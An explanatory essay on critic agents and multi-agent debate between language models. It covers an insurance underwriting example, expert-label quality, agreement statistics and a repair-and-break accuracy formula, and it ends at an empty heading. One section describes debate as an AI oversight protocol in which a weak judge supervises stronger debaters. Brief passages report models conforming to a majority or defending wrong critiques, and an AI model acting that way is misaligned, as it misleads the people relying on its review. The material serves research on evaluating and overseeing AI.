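# Critic agents and multi-agent debate: building them, testing them against expert decisions, and judging small accuracy gains

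## What critic agents and model debates are

A critic agent is a large language model instructed to look for errors in a decision that another model, or the same one, has already made. In a multi-agent debate, several models answer a question, exchange arguments about it and then settle on one answer through a vote, a judge or some other method. Both approaches use extra computation to try to get more decisions right. Researchers have tried them in areas including school mathematics, medical diagnosis, fake news and insurance. Nearly all of this work is recent. *Multi-Agent Debate Strategies* (Motger, Oriol and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 141 studies of debate between language models, the earliest from 2023.

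*Agentic AI for Commercial Insurance Underwriting with Adversarial Self-Critique* (Roy and Singh, 2026) gives the example of a restaurant that applied for insurance. The restaurant declared on its application form that it didn't serve liquor, but the attached menu listed a full bar with cocktails. An underwriter, who decides which risks an insurer takes on and at what price, can bind the policy (commit the insurer to it), decline it, or refer it for a closer look.

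A single model reads the documents and makes a recommendation. Roy and Singh used Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model from 2025. On its own, it missed the contradiction and recommended binding at standard restaurant rates.

In the full system, that first recommendation is a draft, written by a model called the Proposer. A second call to the same model, the Critic, receives the draft and the reasoning behind it, with instructions to act as a sceptical internal reviewer and check every stated fact against the submission. For the restaurant, the Critic flagged the mismatch between the form and the menu. The Proposer then changed its recommendation to binding only after the restaurant had clarified its liquor exposure, with liquor liability cover if necessary. The human underwriter had independently noticed the same problem.

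Du, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate*, introduced a peer debate in which copies of one model answer separately, read one another's answers and revise their own. Roy and Singh did not run a debate on the restaurant, but suppose three copies read its file. Two recommend standard rates, while the third notices the menu and disagrees. Each copy then receives the other two answers and a request for an updated one. Ideally, the two copies that missed the menu go back to it and change their answers. The third copy could instead switch to the majority's answer, and Du and colleagues did find their models rather "agreeable". After a set number of rounds, a vote or another rule settles any remaining disagreement.

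A judged debate would assign the sides in advance. One advocate would argue for standard rates, another for holding back until the restaurant had explained its bar, and a separate judge would read the exchange and decide. Assigning sides guarantees that one advocate looks for an objection, even if no copy of the model would have raised one unprompted, but it also guarantees that one argues for the wrong answer as persuasively as possible.

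Researchers distinguish critics from debates in different ways. Motger and colleagues found no widely accepted definition of multi-agent debate. They counted only discussions in which two or more agents can put forward opposing arguments over several rounds, which excludes one-way feedback and a model reflecting on its own answer. Roy and Singh's Critic is not a debater under that definition, although they describe the arrangement as a one-against-one debate. A system's label is therefore not a reliable indication of how its agents interact, and a result for one arrangement may not hold for another.

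### Terms for the parts and the scores

A model call is one request to a model and its response. The prompt is the input text, which may include instructions, documents and earlier messages. Models process text in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. UVA RC's *Terminology*, a University of Virginia glossary, equates 100 tokens with roughly 75 words, and Anthropic puts a Claude token at about 3.5 English characters.

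Compute use is usually measured in tokens and model calls. A single recommendation on the restaurant takes one call, while a draft, a critique and a revision take three. A peer debate among three copies takes six if each answers once and revises once. The revision calls are long because each copy reads the others' answers as well as the file.

The meaning of "agent" varies more. Motger and colleagues give the common definition, a system built on a language model that can plan, remember, use tools and act towards a goal. Du and colleagues use the word more simply, for one copy of a model taking part in a debate. Most debates use the same underlying model for every agent, as did 81.5% of the approaches in the survey by Motger and colleagues.

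Sampling temperature controls how randomly a model chooses each token. At zero, the model always takes the most probable token, so repeated calls with the same prompt give nearly the same text. Roy and Singh set it to 0.2 for the Proposer and 0.0 for the Critic, for consistency. Settings that low can make a peer debate pointless, because identical copies of a model with identical prompts would have little to disagree about.

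Accuracy is the share of cases in which a system's decision matches the expert label, the decision that qualified people recorded as correct. Roy and Singh report 92% accuracy on 500 cases for the Proposer alone (460 correct decisions) and 96% with the Critic (480).

A false positive is a yes where the right answer was no, and a false negative is a no where the right answer was yes. For an underwriter, the costly error is the false positive, a risky policy that the insurer should never have bound. The Proposer alone would have bound 18 such policies, and adding the Critic reduced that to 5. False negatives fell from 2% of cases to 1%. For the Proposer alone, the 18 false positives and about 10 false negatives account for only about 28 of the 40 errors, presumably because "refer" is a third option that is neither a yes nor a no.

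Roy and Singh also give the Critic a "false positive rate" of 12%, but here the phrase means the share of the Critic's flags that, on human review, pointed to no real problem. What counts as a "positive" can differ between uses of the term, so it is worth checking each time.

Reports of small accuracy gains often include a p-value, which is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the observed one if the two systems were equally accurate. A small p-value makes chance a poor explanation for the difference, but it is not the probability that the difference is due to chance.

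A 95% confidence interval is a range around a measured figure that indicates how much the figure could have varied by chance, depending on which cases were in the test. If researchers drew many new sets of cases and calculated the range the same way each time, about 95% of those ranges would contain the true value.

Roy and Singh report a p-value of 0.003 for the rise from 92% to 96%, and a 95% confidence interval of 94.2% to 97.8% for the higher figure. If the p-value is right, two equally good systems would produce a gap at least that large about three times in a thousand. Both statistics account only for chance. If the expert labels are wrong, or if one system had an unfair advantage, the conclusion can be mistaken even when the p-value is tiny.

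### Two aims under one name

*What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* (Qian, 2026) distinguishes two uses of "debate" with different goals. In debate for oversight, the arguments on each side help a judge evaluate an answer that it might not be able to find or check alone. In debate for answer generation, models exchange and revise answers to improve their joint output.

Model debate began as a proposal for overseeing AI systems. People can teach a system what they want by judging its behaviour, but this breaks down when the task is too complicated for a person to judge. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes a zero-sum game to address this problem. Two agents see a question, each states an answer, they take turns making short statements, and a human judge picks the winner. The proposal depends on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie in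 this game, and Irving and colleagues say that whether this holds in a given setting is an empirical question.

One of their examples shows how a weak judge could supervise a much stronger system. Alice claims to know how many prime numbers there are up to some enormous number. The judge can do sums and test one number for primality, but could never count all the primes. So Alice also has to state the count for the lower half of the range. If her total is false, her count for at least one of the halves must be false too, and her opponent, Bob, points to that half. They repeat this on the half Bob chose, and a range of $2^n$ numbers shrinks to a single number after about $n$ steps. The judge can test that number and see who lied, so Alice's best strategy is to tell the truth at the start.

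Complexity theory, the study of how hard problems are to compute, gives a way to compare what a judge can decide with and without debaters. Let $H$ be the judge's procedure, which returns yes or no in a reasonable (polynomial) time. Judging a question $q$ directly is $H(q)$. Checking an answer $x$ that someone else found is $\exists x\, H(q,x)$, which covers the problems in the class NP. Adding an opponent gives $\exists x\, \forall y\, H(q,x,y)$, which means that some move $x$ leads the judge to say yes whatever the reply $y$. With a polynomial number of alternating moves and perfect play, the same judge can settle any question in PSPACE, a class that contains NP and is widely believed to be far larger.

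Irving and colleagues offer this as an analogy, and human judges and trained models may fall well short of it. In their one experiment, two agents competed to convince an image classifier that saw only six pixels of a handwritten digit. The classifier's accuracy rose from 59.4% to 88.9%, but the experiment involved no human judge and no language.

The original debate scheme assumed that the honest debater could simulate deterministic AI systems for an exponential number of steps. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) points out this limitation and presents protocols in which the honest debater needs only a polynomial number of steps, even against an opponent that uses exponentially many. The Australian AI Safety Institute collaborated on a recent paper with the same aim, *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026).

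Du and colleagues had a more immediate goal of getting better answers from existing models. In their set-up, copies of a ChatGPT model correct one another, with no weaker party that needs help. They test whether the final answer is right.

Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Encouraging Divergent Thinking in Large Language Models through Multi-Agent Debate*, had the same goal but used a format resembling the 2018 game, with two opposed debaters and a judge, so the presence of a judge doesn't show which goal a system serves. They had noticed that a model asked to reflect on its own answer tends to keep it, even when it is wrong. In one of their puzzles, a circle rolls once around another circle with three times its radius, and the model has to work out how many times the rolling circle turns. The model's own answer was three, and it was still three after reflection. When they instructed a second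 model call to disagree, the exchange reached the right answer, four. They ran everything at temperature zero, so the disagreement had to come from the prompts.

The two aims differ in when the debate takes place and in what counts as success. Irving and colleagues treat debate mainly as a way to train agents, and a trained agent can then state its answer without debating. Du and colleagues run a new debate for every question, so each answer requires the extra computation. An oversight debate should make the judge right more often than the judge would be alone, while a debate for better answers has to beat the same models working without one. The restaurant example belongs with the second aim, since an underwriter can read a menu unaided.

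### The devil's advocate

Human groups have appointed official objectors for centuries. The Catholic Church created the office of devil's advocate in 1587 to argue against candidates for sainthood and dropped it in 1983, according to the psychologist Charlan Nemeth in Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018). *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) tested whether the role works as well as real disagreement. Groups of four discussed a management problem by computer while an accomplice typed the same scripted objections every time, either as her own view or as an assigned devil's advocate. People who faced the apparently genuine dissenter came up with more and better solutions, even when compared with people who knew that the advocate believed her own arguments. *Devil′s advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects* (Valacich and Schwenk,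 1995) found that groups with a devil's advocate considered more alternatives and chose a better recommendation than groups using an expert-based approach, which had no objector. A Critic instructed to object is closer to the appointed advocate than to the dissenter, though models may not respond to an assigned role as people do.

### Three questions to ask of a reported gain

In Roy and Singh's test, the Critic produced a net gain of 20 correct decisions out of 500. This is the number of wrong decisions it corrected minus the number of right decisions it changed to wrong ones. Readers need to know whether a difference of that size could be due to chance.

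When adding a critic or a debate raises accuracy, the exchange itself may not be the cause. The system also gets more calls, more tokens and a second chance at the question, any of which might help by itself. Qian notes that an answer can change simply because someone asks the model again, and cites several evaluations in which debate did not reliably beat one well-prompted model or a vote among independent answers. Models can also argue heatedly without changing their answers. When Qian had models debate 50 opinion questions, instructions to be hostile cut the share of replies reporting strong agreement to below 20%, yet in over 90% of comparisons the models ended on the option they had started with. Roy and Singh compared their full system with manual underwriting and with the Proposer alone. They had no condition in which the Proposer reconsidered without hearing criticism, so their design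 can't separate the value of the Critic's objections from that of a second look.

Roy and Singh tested one model on curated cases under one insurer's guidelines, so the gain may not recur on other kinds of cases. They treat their figures as upper bounds on the system's performance in production. Their p-value applies only to further cases of the same kind. An insurer whose files are messier, or whose underwriters would have labelled the restaurant differently, would need to run the test again.

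## Choosing cases and expert labels

Mistakes in the expert labels distort any accuracy figure based on those labels. It was easy to establish that the restaurant had an undeclared bar, because anyone could see it on the menu. Many professional decisions are less clear, so whoever builds a test must first decide how to determine what counts as correct.

### Where the right answers come from

One way to produce expert labels is to have several experts decide each case separately and a senior colleague resolve their disagreements, a step called adjudication. Moll, Lübberstedt and colleagues (2026) did this in *Agentic clinical reasoning over longitudinal myeloma records* to test a system that answers questions about patients with multiple myeloma, a blood cancer. Two of four oncologists answered each of 500 questions without seeing each other's answers or the system's. They agreed on 65.2%.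 After adjudication by a senior haematologist, the researchers kept another 28.6% and dropped the remaining 6.2%, leaving 469 questions.

Adjudication relies heavily on one person's judgment. In this study, the adjudicator had also drafted the questions, and nobody independently reviewed the rulings. Dropping cases after a disagreement probably makes a test easier than the real work.

A documented outcome, such as a diagnosis that a biopsy later confirmed, depends less on opinion, but the cases with missing outcomes are often not a random sample. *The methodological quality of three foundational law enforcement drug influence evaluation validation studies* describes two studies in which people had a toxicology test only if a police officer had already judged them to be on drugs. Drug users whom the officers missed never had the test, so the studies didn't count those misses, a problem called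 verification bias. An insurer's records have a similar gap because it sees claims only on policies it bound. Outcomes also depend partly on luck, since a restaurant that was a good risk can still burn down.

An exam key is the easiest to score against, but exam writers make mistakes too. *LiveClin* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) built multiple-choice questions from published medical case reports. Reviewing physicians passed 92.5% of the questions that other physicians wrote, 84.5% of those a language model wrote alone, and 93.0% of those it wrote when a critic model sent flawed questions back for revision.

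Some answer keys come from models, with much less checking. MedCalc-Bench, a widely used test of medical score calculations, used GPT-4 to extract facts from each patient note. Ye, Tawfik and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight*, estimated that at least 27% of its test labels were wrong or impossible to calculate from the note. They ran Gemini 2.5 Pro five times on each case, without showing it the old label, and generally kept a new label only if four runs agreed. Physicians then worked out 50 of the most disputed cases without seeing either label. Their answers matched the new label in 37 cases and the old label in 10. Only one physician handled each case, and the five runs could all have misread a note in the same way.

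### How far experts agree

Two experts will sometimes agree by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of cases on which they agree, and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree if each answered at random but kept the same overall proportion of each answer. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means only the agreement expected by chance.

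Suppose two underwriters each bind or decline the same 100 applications. They agree on 80, binding 60 and declining 20. On the other 20, each binds ten that the other declines. Each binds 70 in total, so the agreement expected by chance is $0.7 \times 0.7 + 0.3 \times 0.3 = 0.58$. Kappa is $(0.80 - 0.58)/(1 - 0.58)$, or about 0.52. On a commonly used scale, 0.41 to 0.60 is moderate agreement and 0.61 to 0.80 is substantial.

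Kappa can be low even when experts usually agree, if almost every case has the same answer. If two underwriters reviewing 100 applications both bind 79, both decline one and split on 20, they agree on 80%, but kappa is about zero. *The Validity Gap in Health AI Evaluation* (2026) reports kappas of 0.00 to 0.18 between two physicians who gave identical ratings 83–87% of the time. It helps to report raw agreement and kappa together.

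Physicians often reach only moderate agreement even when the answers are more balanced. Moll and colleagues found a kappa of 0.69 for simple look-ups and 0.57 for the hardest questions. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026), ten physicians marked open clinical answers with average kappas of 0.555 to 0.656, depending on which model wrote the answers. Some disagreement is harmless. In the myeloma study, 39.2% of the disagreements that went to the haematologist were between equivalent answers, and only 8.4% were clinically significant.

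Disagreement between experts matters more when it follows a pattern. In *OpenMTB-Audit* (2026), two oncologists labelled 50 cancer cases as supported, partially supported, unsupported or having insufficient information. The first matched the reference labels on all 50 cases and the second on 34. The second matched 19 of the 20 "unsupported" labels but only one of the ten "insufficient information" labels. A Critic that pushed a system towards asking for more information could therefore look helpful when scored against the first oncologist's labels and harmful when scored against the second's.

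### Labellers who have seen the model's answer

Showing labellers a model's suggestions changes the labels they give. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) tested this with 410 crowdworkers on subjective tasks. Those who saw suggestions were no faster, but they felt more confident and their labels moved towards the model's. Scoring the model against their answers raised its F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that combines false positives and false negatives, by as much as 0.56 on some labels. Experts may resist suggestions better than crowdworkers do, but it is safer not to rely on that. In *WhoSaidIt* (2026), annotators saw the model's output only after recording their own judgement.

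For a critic system, experts should label the original file before they see the draft or the critique. An expert who reads a persuasive critique first may mark the Critic's opinion as correct.

### What wrong labels do to a measured gain

Suppose that every decision is yes or no, and that each label has the same probability $e$ of being wrong, whatever the case and whatever the systems answered. A system with true accuracy $a$ matches the label when both are right or both are wrong. Its expected measured accuracy $m$ is therefore

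$$m = a(1-e) + (1-a)e = e + a(1-2e).$$

Suppose each case has two possible answers, a fraction $e$ of the labels is wrong, and label errors are independent of the system's errors. A system with true accuracy $a$ then has an expected measured accuracy of $e + (1-2e)a$. With 5% of labels wrong, a perfect system scores 95%. The first $e$ cancels out when two systems are compared, so the measured difference is the true difference multiplied by $1-2e$, or 0.9 in this example. A rise from 92% to 96% would measure as a rise from 87.8% to 91.4%, which is 3.6 points instead of 4. With more than two possible answers, the factor lies between $1-2e$ and $1-e$, because a wrong decision doesn't always match a wrong label.

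Label errors in MedCalc-Bench limited how high an accurate model could score. Ye and colleagues obtained confident new labels for 887 cases, and about 32% of the old labels conflicted with them. A system that reproduced every new label would have scored only about 68% against the old ones. Four leading models scored between 62.5% and 69.4% against the old labels, so matching every new label would not have raised the best model's score. Against the new labels, the same four models scored 16 to 23 points higher.

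Random label errors make a real gain look smaller on average, but they don't create a gain where none exists. Label errors that favour one system can make it look better than an equally accurate one. For example, suppose two systems are each truly right on 460 of 500 cases, and 25 of the labels are wrong. System A is right on all 25 mislabelled cases, so it loses credit for them and scores 435, or 87%. System B makes the same mistake as the label on 20 of the 25 and is right on the other five. It gains credit for 20 wrong answers, loses credit for five right ones, and scores 475, or 95%. The eight-point gap comes entirely from the labels, and adding more cases of the same kind won't remove it. This could easily happen if the labels came from B's own underlying model, or from people who had seen B's answers.

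Correcting labels can favour one system too. In the myeloma study, the haematologist reviewed 115 answers that differed from the reference and found 11 where the system was right and the label was wrong. Crediting the system with those 11 would raise its score by up to 2.3 points, compared with its 3.8-point lead over the same model reading as much of the record as would fit. The review didn't cover cases where the system and the label agreed, and both may be wrong in some of those.

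*Diagnostic test evaluation methodology*, a systematic review, advises against rechecking only the discordant results because this produces biased estimates. In *Multi-Stage Fine-Tuning of Pathology Foundation Models with Head-Diverse Ensembling* (2026), haematologists reviewed every disagreement between model and label, along with a random sample of agreements. It also helps to hide from reviewers which cases are suspect, as *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) did with images that an algorithm had flagged.

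### Free-text answers scored by a model

A program can check whether a system chose "bind" or "decline", but grading a written diagnosis requires knowing, for example, that "heart attack" and "myocardial infarction" mean the same thing. Researchers often have another language model, called a judge, do this grading. This judge scores finished answers, whereas the judge in a judged debate picks the answer.

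Model judges can be too generous. In *Evaluating Legal Reasoning Traces with Legal Issue Tree Rubrics* (2025), they accepted legal concepts that were merely similar to the correct one, while lawyers did not. Model judges can also disagree with one another. In *Statistically Significant Results On Biases and Errors of LLMs* (2025), three models with identical instructions had an average kappa of only 0.118. Taking a majority vote does not always help. In *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026), the majority vote of three judges had a kappa of 0.74 with human consensus, about the same as the best single judge's 0.75.

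Good overall agreement can hide a bias towards one system. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) gives an example with 860 student essays on four topics. A panel of six model judges had a kappa of 0.66 with human raters. The panel's scores differed highly significantly between topics (p = 0.00019), but the human scores for the same essays did not differ significantly (p = 0.47). The panel had overrated one topic by 0.15 points on a five-point scale and slightly underrated another.

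The same thing could happen when comparing a critic system with its Proposer. Model judges tend to give longer answers higher scores, and an answer revised to meet objections may well be longer than the draft. The revised answer could then score higher only because it is longer.

To check for this, people should score both systems' answers on a random sample of the cases, without knowing which system wrote each answer. Suppose the judge's scores show a gain of four points on 500 cases. On a random 100 of those, the judge's scores show a gain of five points and the human scores show a gain of two. The judge overstates the gain by about three points, so the corrected estimate is one point. The confidence interval has to include the uncertainty in this correction, which is based on only 100 cases. Arawjo uses prediction-powered inference, which makes the correction, accounts for its uncertainty,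 and adjusts how much weight the judge's scores get.

Arawjo recommends having humans score at least 30 cases per system and correcting the judge's scores even when its agreement with humans looks high. In one simulation with a biased judge, the false-positive rate was about 37% instead of the intended 5%, despite a kappa of 0.81. At a kappa of about 0.6, adding corrected judge scores is worth roughly as much as having 1.5 times as many human labels. Arawjo considers a judge with a kappa below about 0.4 not worth using.

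### Choosing cases by difficulty

The share of hard cases in a test can change the size of the gain. Moll and colleagues' system, which plans its search through the records, beat the model reading the records in one go by 1.0 points on 200 simple look-ups, 3.9 on 179 intermediate questions that span several records and 9.4 on the 90 hardest questions. Only the last difference was statistically significant. If a hospital's real questions were 80% look-ups, 15% intermediate and 5% hard, the same gains would average about 1.9 points, compared with 3.8 on the test. It makes sense to include extra hard cases to have enough to measure, then report each level separately and weight the total by the mix in actual use.

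Someone has to define "hard" first, and experts may not agree on it. The physicians who marked the German clinical answers also rated how difficult the questions were, and their Krippendorff's alpha, another measure of agreement, was only 0.208. Countable features, such as the number of documents a question draws on, are probably a better basis for the definition.

Choosing cases that a model got wrong is risky, because a model also appears to fail when the label is wrong. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) examined a benchmark of hard images and estimated from human labels that 36% of them had no correct answer on record. Choosing failures also biases the comparison in the Critic's favor. If the Proposer was wrong on every test case, the Critic can correct its decisions but can't change a right decision to a wrong one.

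### Keeping the test cases unseen

If the test cases were in a model's training data, the model can recall an answer without working it out. This is called data leakage, and public tests are especially prone to it. In *Agentic AI in medicine*, Fan, Tong and colleagues (2026) reviewed 557 studies of medical agents and found that public benchmarks were among the main sources of evidence, along with simulations, retrospective data and small expert evaluations.

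Wang and colleagues compared GPT-5's results on case reports from before and after its training data ended. GPT-5 got every question right on 45.0% of the earlier cases, and the figure was nearly ten percentage points lower for the later ones. Some of that drop may reflect medical knowledge the model had not learned, so the drop doesn't measure leakage alone.

If the Proposer and the Critic are the same model, leakage mostly raises the starting accuracy and leaves fewer errors to fix. Leakage is a bigger problem when the Critic is a newer model, because its training data may include answers that the Proposer's doesn't. An apparent gain from criticism could then come from memorized answers. The safest cases are private or newer than the training data of every model in the system. Wang and colleagues plan to replace their whole test set every January and July for this reason.

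The people who write the prompts can leak information as well. Suppose someone tries 20 Critic prompts on the same 200 cases, all with a true accuracy of 92%. If their errors were independent, the best of the 20 would score about 3.6 points too high by luck. Real prompts share many errors, so the effect would be smaller, but it could still account for much of a small gain.

Prompt tuning needs cases that are separate from the final test. Moll and colleagues set aside ten patients for development before they built the system, and tested on different patients. Splitting by patient matters because several questions can draw on the same record. A model judge also needs separate tuning cases, because adjusting its prompt on the human-scored sample would hide some of its errors. If someone reads the errors on the final test and then changes a prompt, the next test needs new cases.

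## Building a critic

A critic loop follows the draft, critique and revision steps of the restaurant example, then adds a fourth, in which the system accepts the result or escalates it to a person or a stronger model. Every design choice in the loop affects accuracy by changing how many wrong decisions the loop corrects or how many right ones it makes wrong.

### The repair-and-break formula

Let $a$ be the Proposer's accuracy before any criticism. Let $r$ be the repair rate, the share of its wrong decisions that the loop turns right, and $h$ the break rate, the share of its right decisions that the loop turns wrong. Afterwards, the right decisions are the ones that were right and survived, $a(1-h)$, plus the repaired ones, $(1-a)r$. Subtracting the original $a$ gives the change in accuracy:

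$$a(1-h) + (1-a)r - a = (1-a)r - ah$$

The loop helps only if its break rate $h$ is below $r(1-a)/a$. Suppose it repairs half of all wrong decisions. A Proposer with 92% accuracy on 500 cases makes 40 errors, so the loop repairs 20. It loses that gain if it also breaks 20 of the 460 right decisions, or 4.3%. At 50% accuracy, the loop repairs 125 decisions and does harm only if it breaks more than half of the right ones.

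The formula is simple arithmetic, so it holds for any method that changes first answers, but $r$ and $h$ have to be measured for each combination of models and cases. A strong Proposer's remaining errors are probably harder to repair than a weak one's, so a repair rate measured with one may not apply to the other.

*From Questions to Queries to Insights* (2026) reports results for a system that answers questions about road crashes by querying a database. The system alone got 242 of 300 questions right, or 80.7%. Adding simple rule checks fixed one wrong answer and broke no right ones. A model judge fixed two and broke two. A larger set-up, with the judge, the rules and a vote among five candidate answers, fixed six and broke 23, which cut accuracy to 75.0%. It fixed about 10% of the wrong answers (6 of 58) and broke about 10% of the right ones (23 of 242), but accuracy fell because there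 were about four times as many right answers as wrong ones.

*Where Does Agent Reliability Come From?* (Dastidar, 2026) splits the repair rate and the break rate into two factors each. The repair rate is the share of wrong decisions the Critic flags (the catch rate) times the share of those that the revision corrects (the fix rate). The break rate is the share of correct decisions the Critic flags (the false-alarm rate) times the share of those that the revision makes wrong. Both formulas assume that decisions the Critic doesn't flag stay as they are.

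Dastidar measured these rates on spreadsheet tasks for Leni, a commercial AI analyst made by Dastidar's own company. A program recalculated each workbook, and a small model compared the results with the task. This check covered 397 workbooks, 40 of which contained errors. It flagged eight of the 40 and none of the 357 correct ones, and the system repaired six. The catch rate was 20%, the fix rate 75% and the repair rate 15%. The six repairs raised accuracy on the full set of 400 tasks by 1.5 percentage points.

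All of the checker's flags were correct, but it missed four out of five errors, so the accuracy of a Critic's flags is a poor measure of how many errors it catches. Better detection could help more than better repair. Catching the 32 missed errors could add up to 8 points, while fixing the two that the checker caught but the system didn't repair would add only 0.5.

### When the first answer is already reliable

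Under the formula, a critic can add less as the Proposer improves. *When Verification Hurts* (Yasir, Tithi and colleagues, 2026) seems to confirm this. Verification helped when the feedback under review was unreliable, but lowered performance by 4 to 6 points when the feedback was already reliable. This drop is not the effect of adding a verifier to a system that had none.

Yasir and colleagues used 516 half-finished logic proofs from an undergraduate course. A model acting as the student proposed the next step and could revise it after one round of feedback from another copy of the same model. In the Tutor condition, the feedback model was given only the correct next step. In the Teacher condition, it was also given the rule and the statements that led to that step. In the Judge condition, it received everything the Teacher had plus the Tutor's feedback, which it improved or overrode.

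The table gives the student's accuracy after each kind of feedback. Rule accuracy is how often the Tutor correctly identified the rule behind the step. Yasir and colleagues use it as a proxy for how reliable the Tutor's feedback was.

| Model | Tutor's rule accuracy (%) | After Tutor (%) | After Teacher (%) | After Judge (%) | Judge minus Tutor | Judge minus Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
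| Llama-3.3-70B | 24.7 | 24.3 | 34.4 | 39.3 | +15.0 | +4.9 |
| Mistral-Large | 54.8 | 38.4 | 41.7 | 56.4 | +18.0 | +14.7 |
| GPT-4.1 | 58.3 | 42.8 | 61.2 | 75.4 | +32.6 | +14.1 |
| GPT-o3 | 60.1 | 48.3 | 61.2 | 75.6 | +27.3 | +14.3 |
| Qwen-3-32B | 70.2 | 60.4 | 63.6 | 66.9 | +6.5 | +3.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 84.9 | 76.6 | 84.3 | 79.8 | +3.3 | −4.5 |
| Gemini-1.5-Pro | 85.8 | 73.9 | 78.8 | 73.0 | −1.0 | −5.8 |

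The reported loss for the two strongest models is the gap between the Judge and the Teacher, a different source of feedback that has the full solution. Compared with the Tutor's feedback, which the Judge was checking, the Judge lowered Gemini's score by 1.0 point and raised DeepSeek's by 3.3 points.

The comparison with the Tutor is also flawed, because the Judge had more of the solution than the Tutor did, which may explain some of the large gains for weaker models. Yasir and colleagues also had the Judge check feedback from the Teacher, which had the same information as the Judge. That helped DeepSeek by about 4 points but was neutral or harmful for the other six models.

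The study is decent evidence that a verifier adds less when the feedback is already good. The evidence that it does harm is weaker, since it rests on two older models and depends on which comparison is used. Harm is plausible, though, because three teachers who rated samples of the feedback found that when the Judge overrode good Tutor feedback, the replacement was often too abstract for the student to act on.

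### Using the same model or another one

The Proposer should give the Critic its evidence along with its decision, so that the Critic has specific claims to check. The system should store that first decision, because otherwise nobody can later count repairs (wrong decisions corrected) and breaks (correct decisions made wrong).

The simplest Critic is a second call to the Proposer's own model. Early tests of this idea went badly. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested whether models could review and correct their own answers without outside information. According to the summary in *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique* (Bohnet, Kamienny and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4 and Llama-2 both became less accurate on school mathematics and common-sense questions, and changed some right answers to wrong ones. Stronger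 models tended to lose less accuracy.

Bohnet and colleagues at Google DeepMind then got large gains in planning from self-critique. In their main task, Blocksworld, a model must list the moves that rearrange stacks of blocks into a target pattern. They then prompt the same model to check its plan one move at a time. The prompt lists what must be true before each type of move and what the move changes. If the model finds a fault, it writes a new plan with all its earlier plans and critiques in view, for up to ten rounds.

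Gemini 1.5 Pro's accuracy on problems with three to five blocks rose from 49.8% to 89.3%, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rose from 68% to 89.5%. Gemma-2 27B, a smaller model, didn't improve on Blocksworld. The baseline was a single plan, so the loop also had the advantage of up to ten extra attempts.

Bohnet and colleagues attribute the difference from the earlier results to the type of task. A plan comes with explicit rules that the model can check each move against, while a word problem rarely lists what counts as a valid step. Starting accuracy of about 50% also left many errors to fix. I expect professional decisions to resemble planning when written guidelines settle them, and the earlier reasoning tests when they depend on judgement.

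*VeriHarness* (2026) lists reasons why a second call to the same model can catch errors from the first. The second call can concentrate on testing particular claims instead of producing a whole answer. It can also look up a source for a doubtful claim, and if it sees several attempts at the task, it can check the points where they differ.

A model may still be at a disadvantage when checking its own work. When Dastidar replaced Leni's small checker with the large model that had edited the workbooks, the number of repaired tasks fell from six to two. This was a single run and didn't test a large model from another company, so the small checker's advantage could come from its special training as much as from its independence. *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses* (2026) compared 17 designs on seven coding models and found that a separate, low-cost critic offered a better trade-off between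 accuracy and cost than having the working model check itself before finishing.

A Critic may not need to be as capable as the Proposer. *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (2026) used GPT-5.4 as a stand-in for the truth and found that GPT-3.5 Turbo answered only 15.7% of questions correctly, but its verdicts on critiques matched GPT-5.4's 95.3% of the time. If most critiques deserve the same verdict, though, this raw agreement overstates how well GPT-3.5 Turbo judges critiques.

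### Trained critics and training on critiques

Another option is to train a model specifically to criticise. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, trained language models at OpenAI to write critiques of summaries. People who read the critiques found flaws they would otherwise have missed. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), also at OpenAI, trained a critic for computer code in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*. It caught more bugs than paid human reviewers did, but it also reported bugs that didn't exist. People working with the critic reported fewer nonexistent bugs than the critic did alone. In both projects a person read the critiques and could dismiss bad objections, whereas an automatic loop needs a model to do this.

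More recent work uses critiques to train the model that does the task. In *Beyond Corrected Actions*, Zeng, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had an expert model review the steps that a student model took in customer-service and online-shopping tasks. For each wrong step, the expert wrote an explanation of the mistake and a corrected step. Students trained on both did better than students trained on the corrected steps alone in all eight comparisons, by 8.4 points on average. The largest gain was 27 points, for a small model on the shopping task. The critic runs only during training, so it adds no computation afterwards.

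The expert's advantage came mostly from having access to the reference solution and the scoring criteria. Removing that information cut the students' success by 7.5 points on average. Replacing the expert's detailed instructions with minimal ones made less difference. A Critic in use never has the reference solution, so these gains don't show how well it would do.

A critic can write a wrong critique even when it has seen the right answer. In *Learning from Supervision with Semantic and Episodic Memory*, Hassell, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave critics the correct labels for past cases and stored their critiques for the model to consult on new ones. Some critics still defended their own wrong answers. This happened less when each critic had to restate the correct answer before explaining anything. The best version of the method beat the unaided model by 8.1 points on average, but it helped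 little on a set of technical medical questions, where the facts in one case are rarely relevant to another.

If the critic is weaker than the model being trained, its critiques need filtering. *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026) describes a filter that keeps a critique only if the strong model reaches a correct answer after reading it and the critique is relevant and useful as guidance. The second condition removes vague critiques that were followed by a correct answer only by luck.

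### What the critic sees and what it looks for

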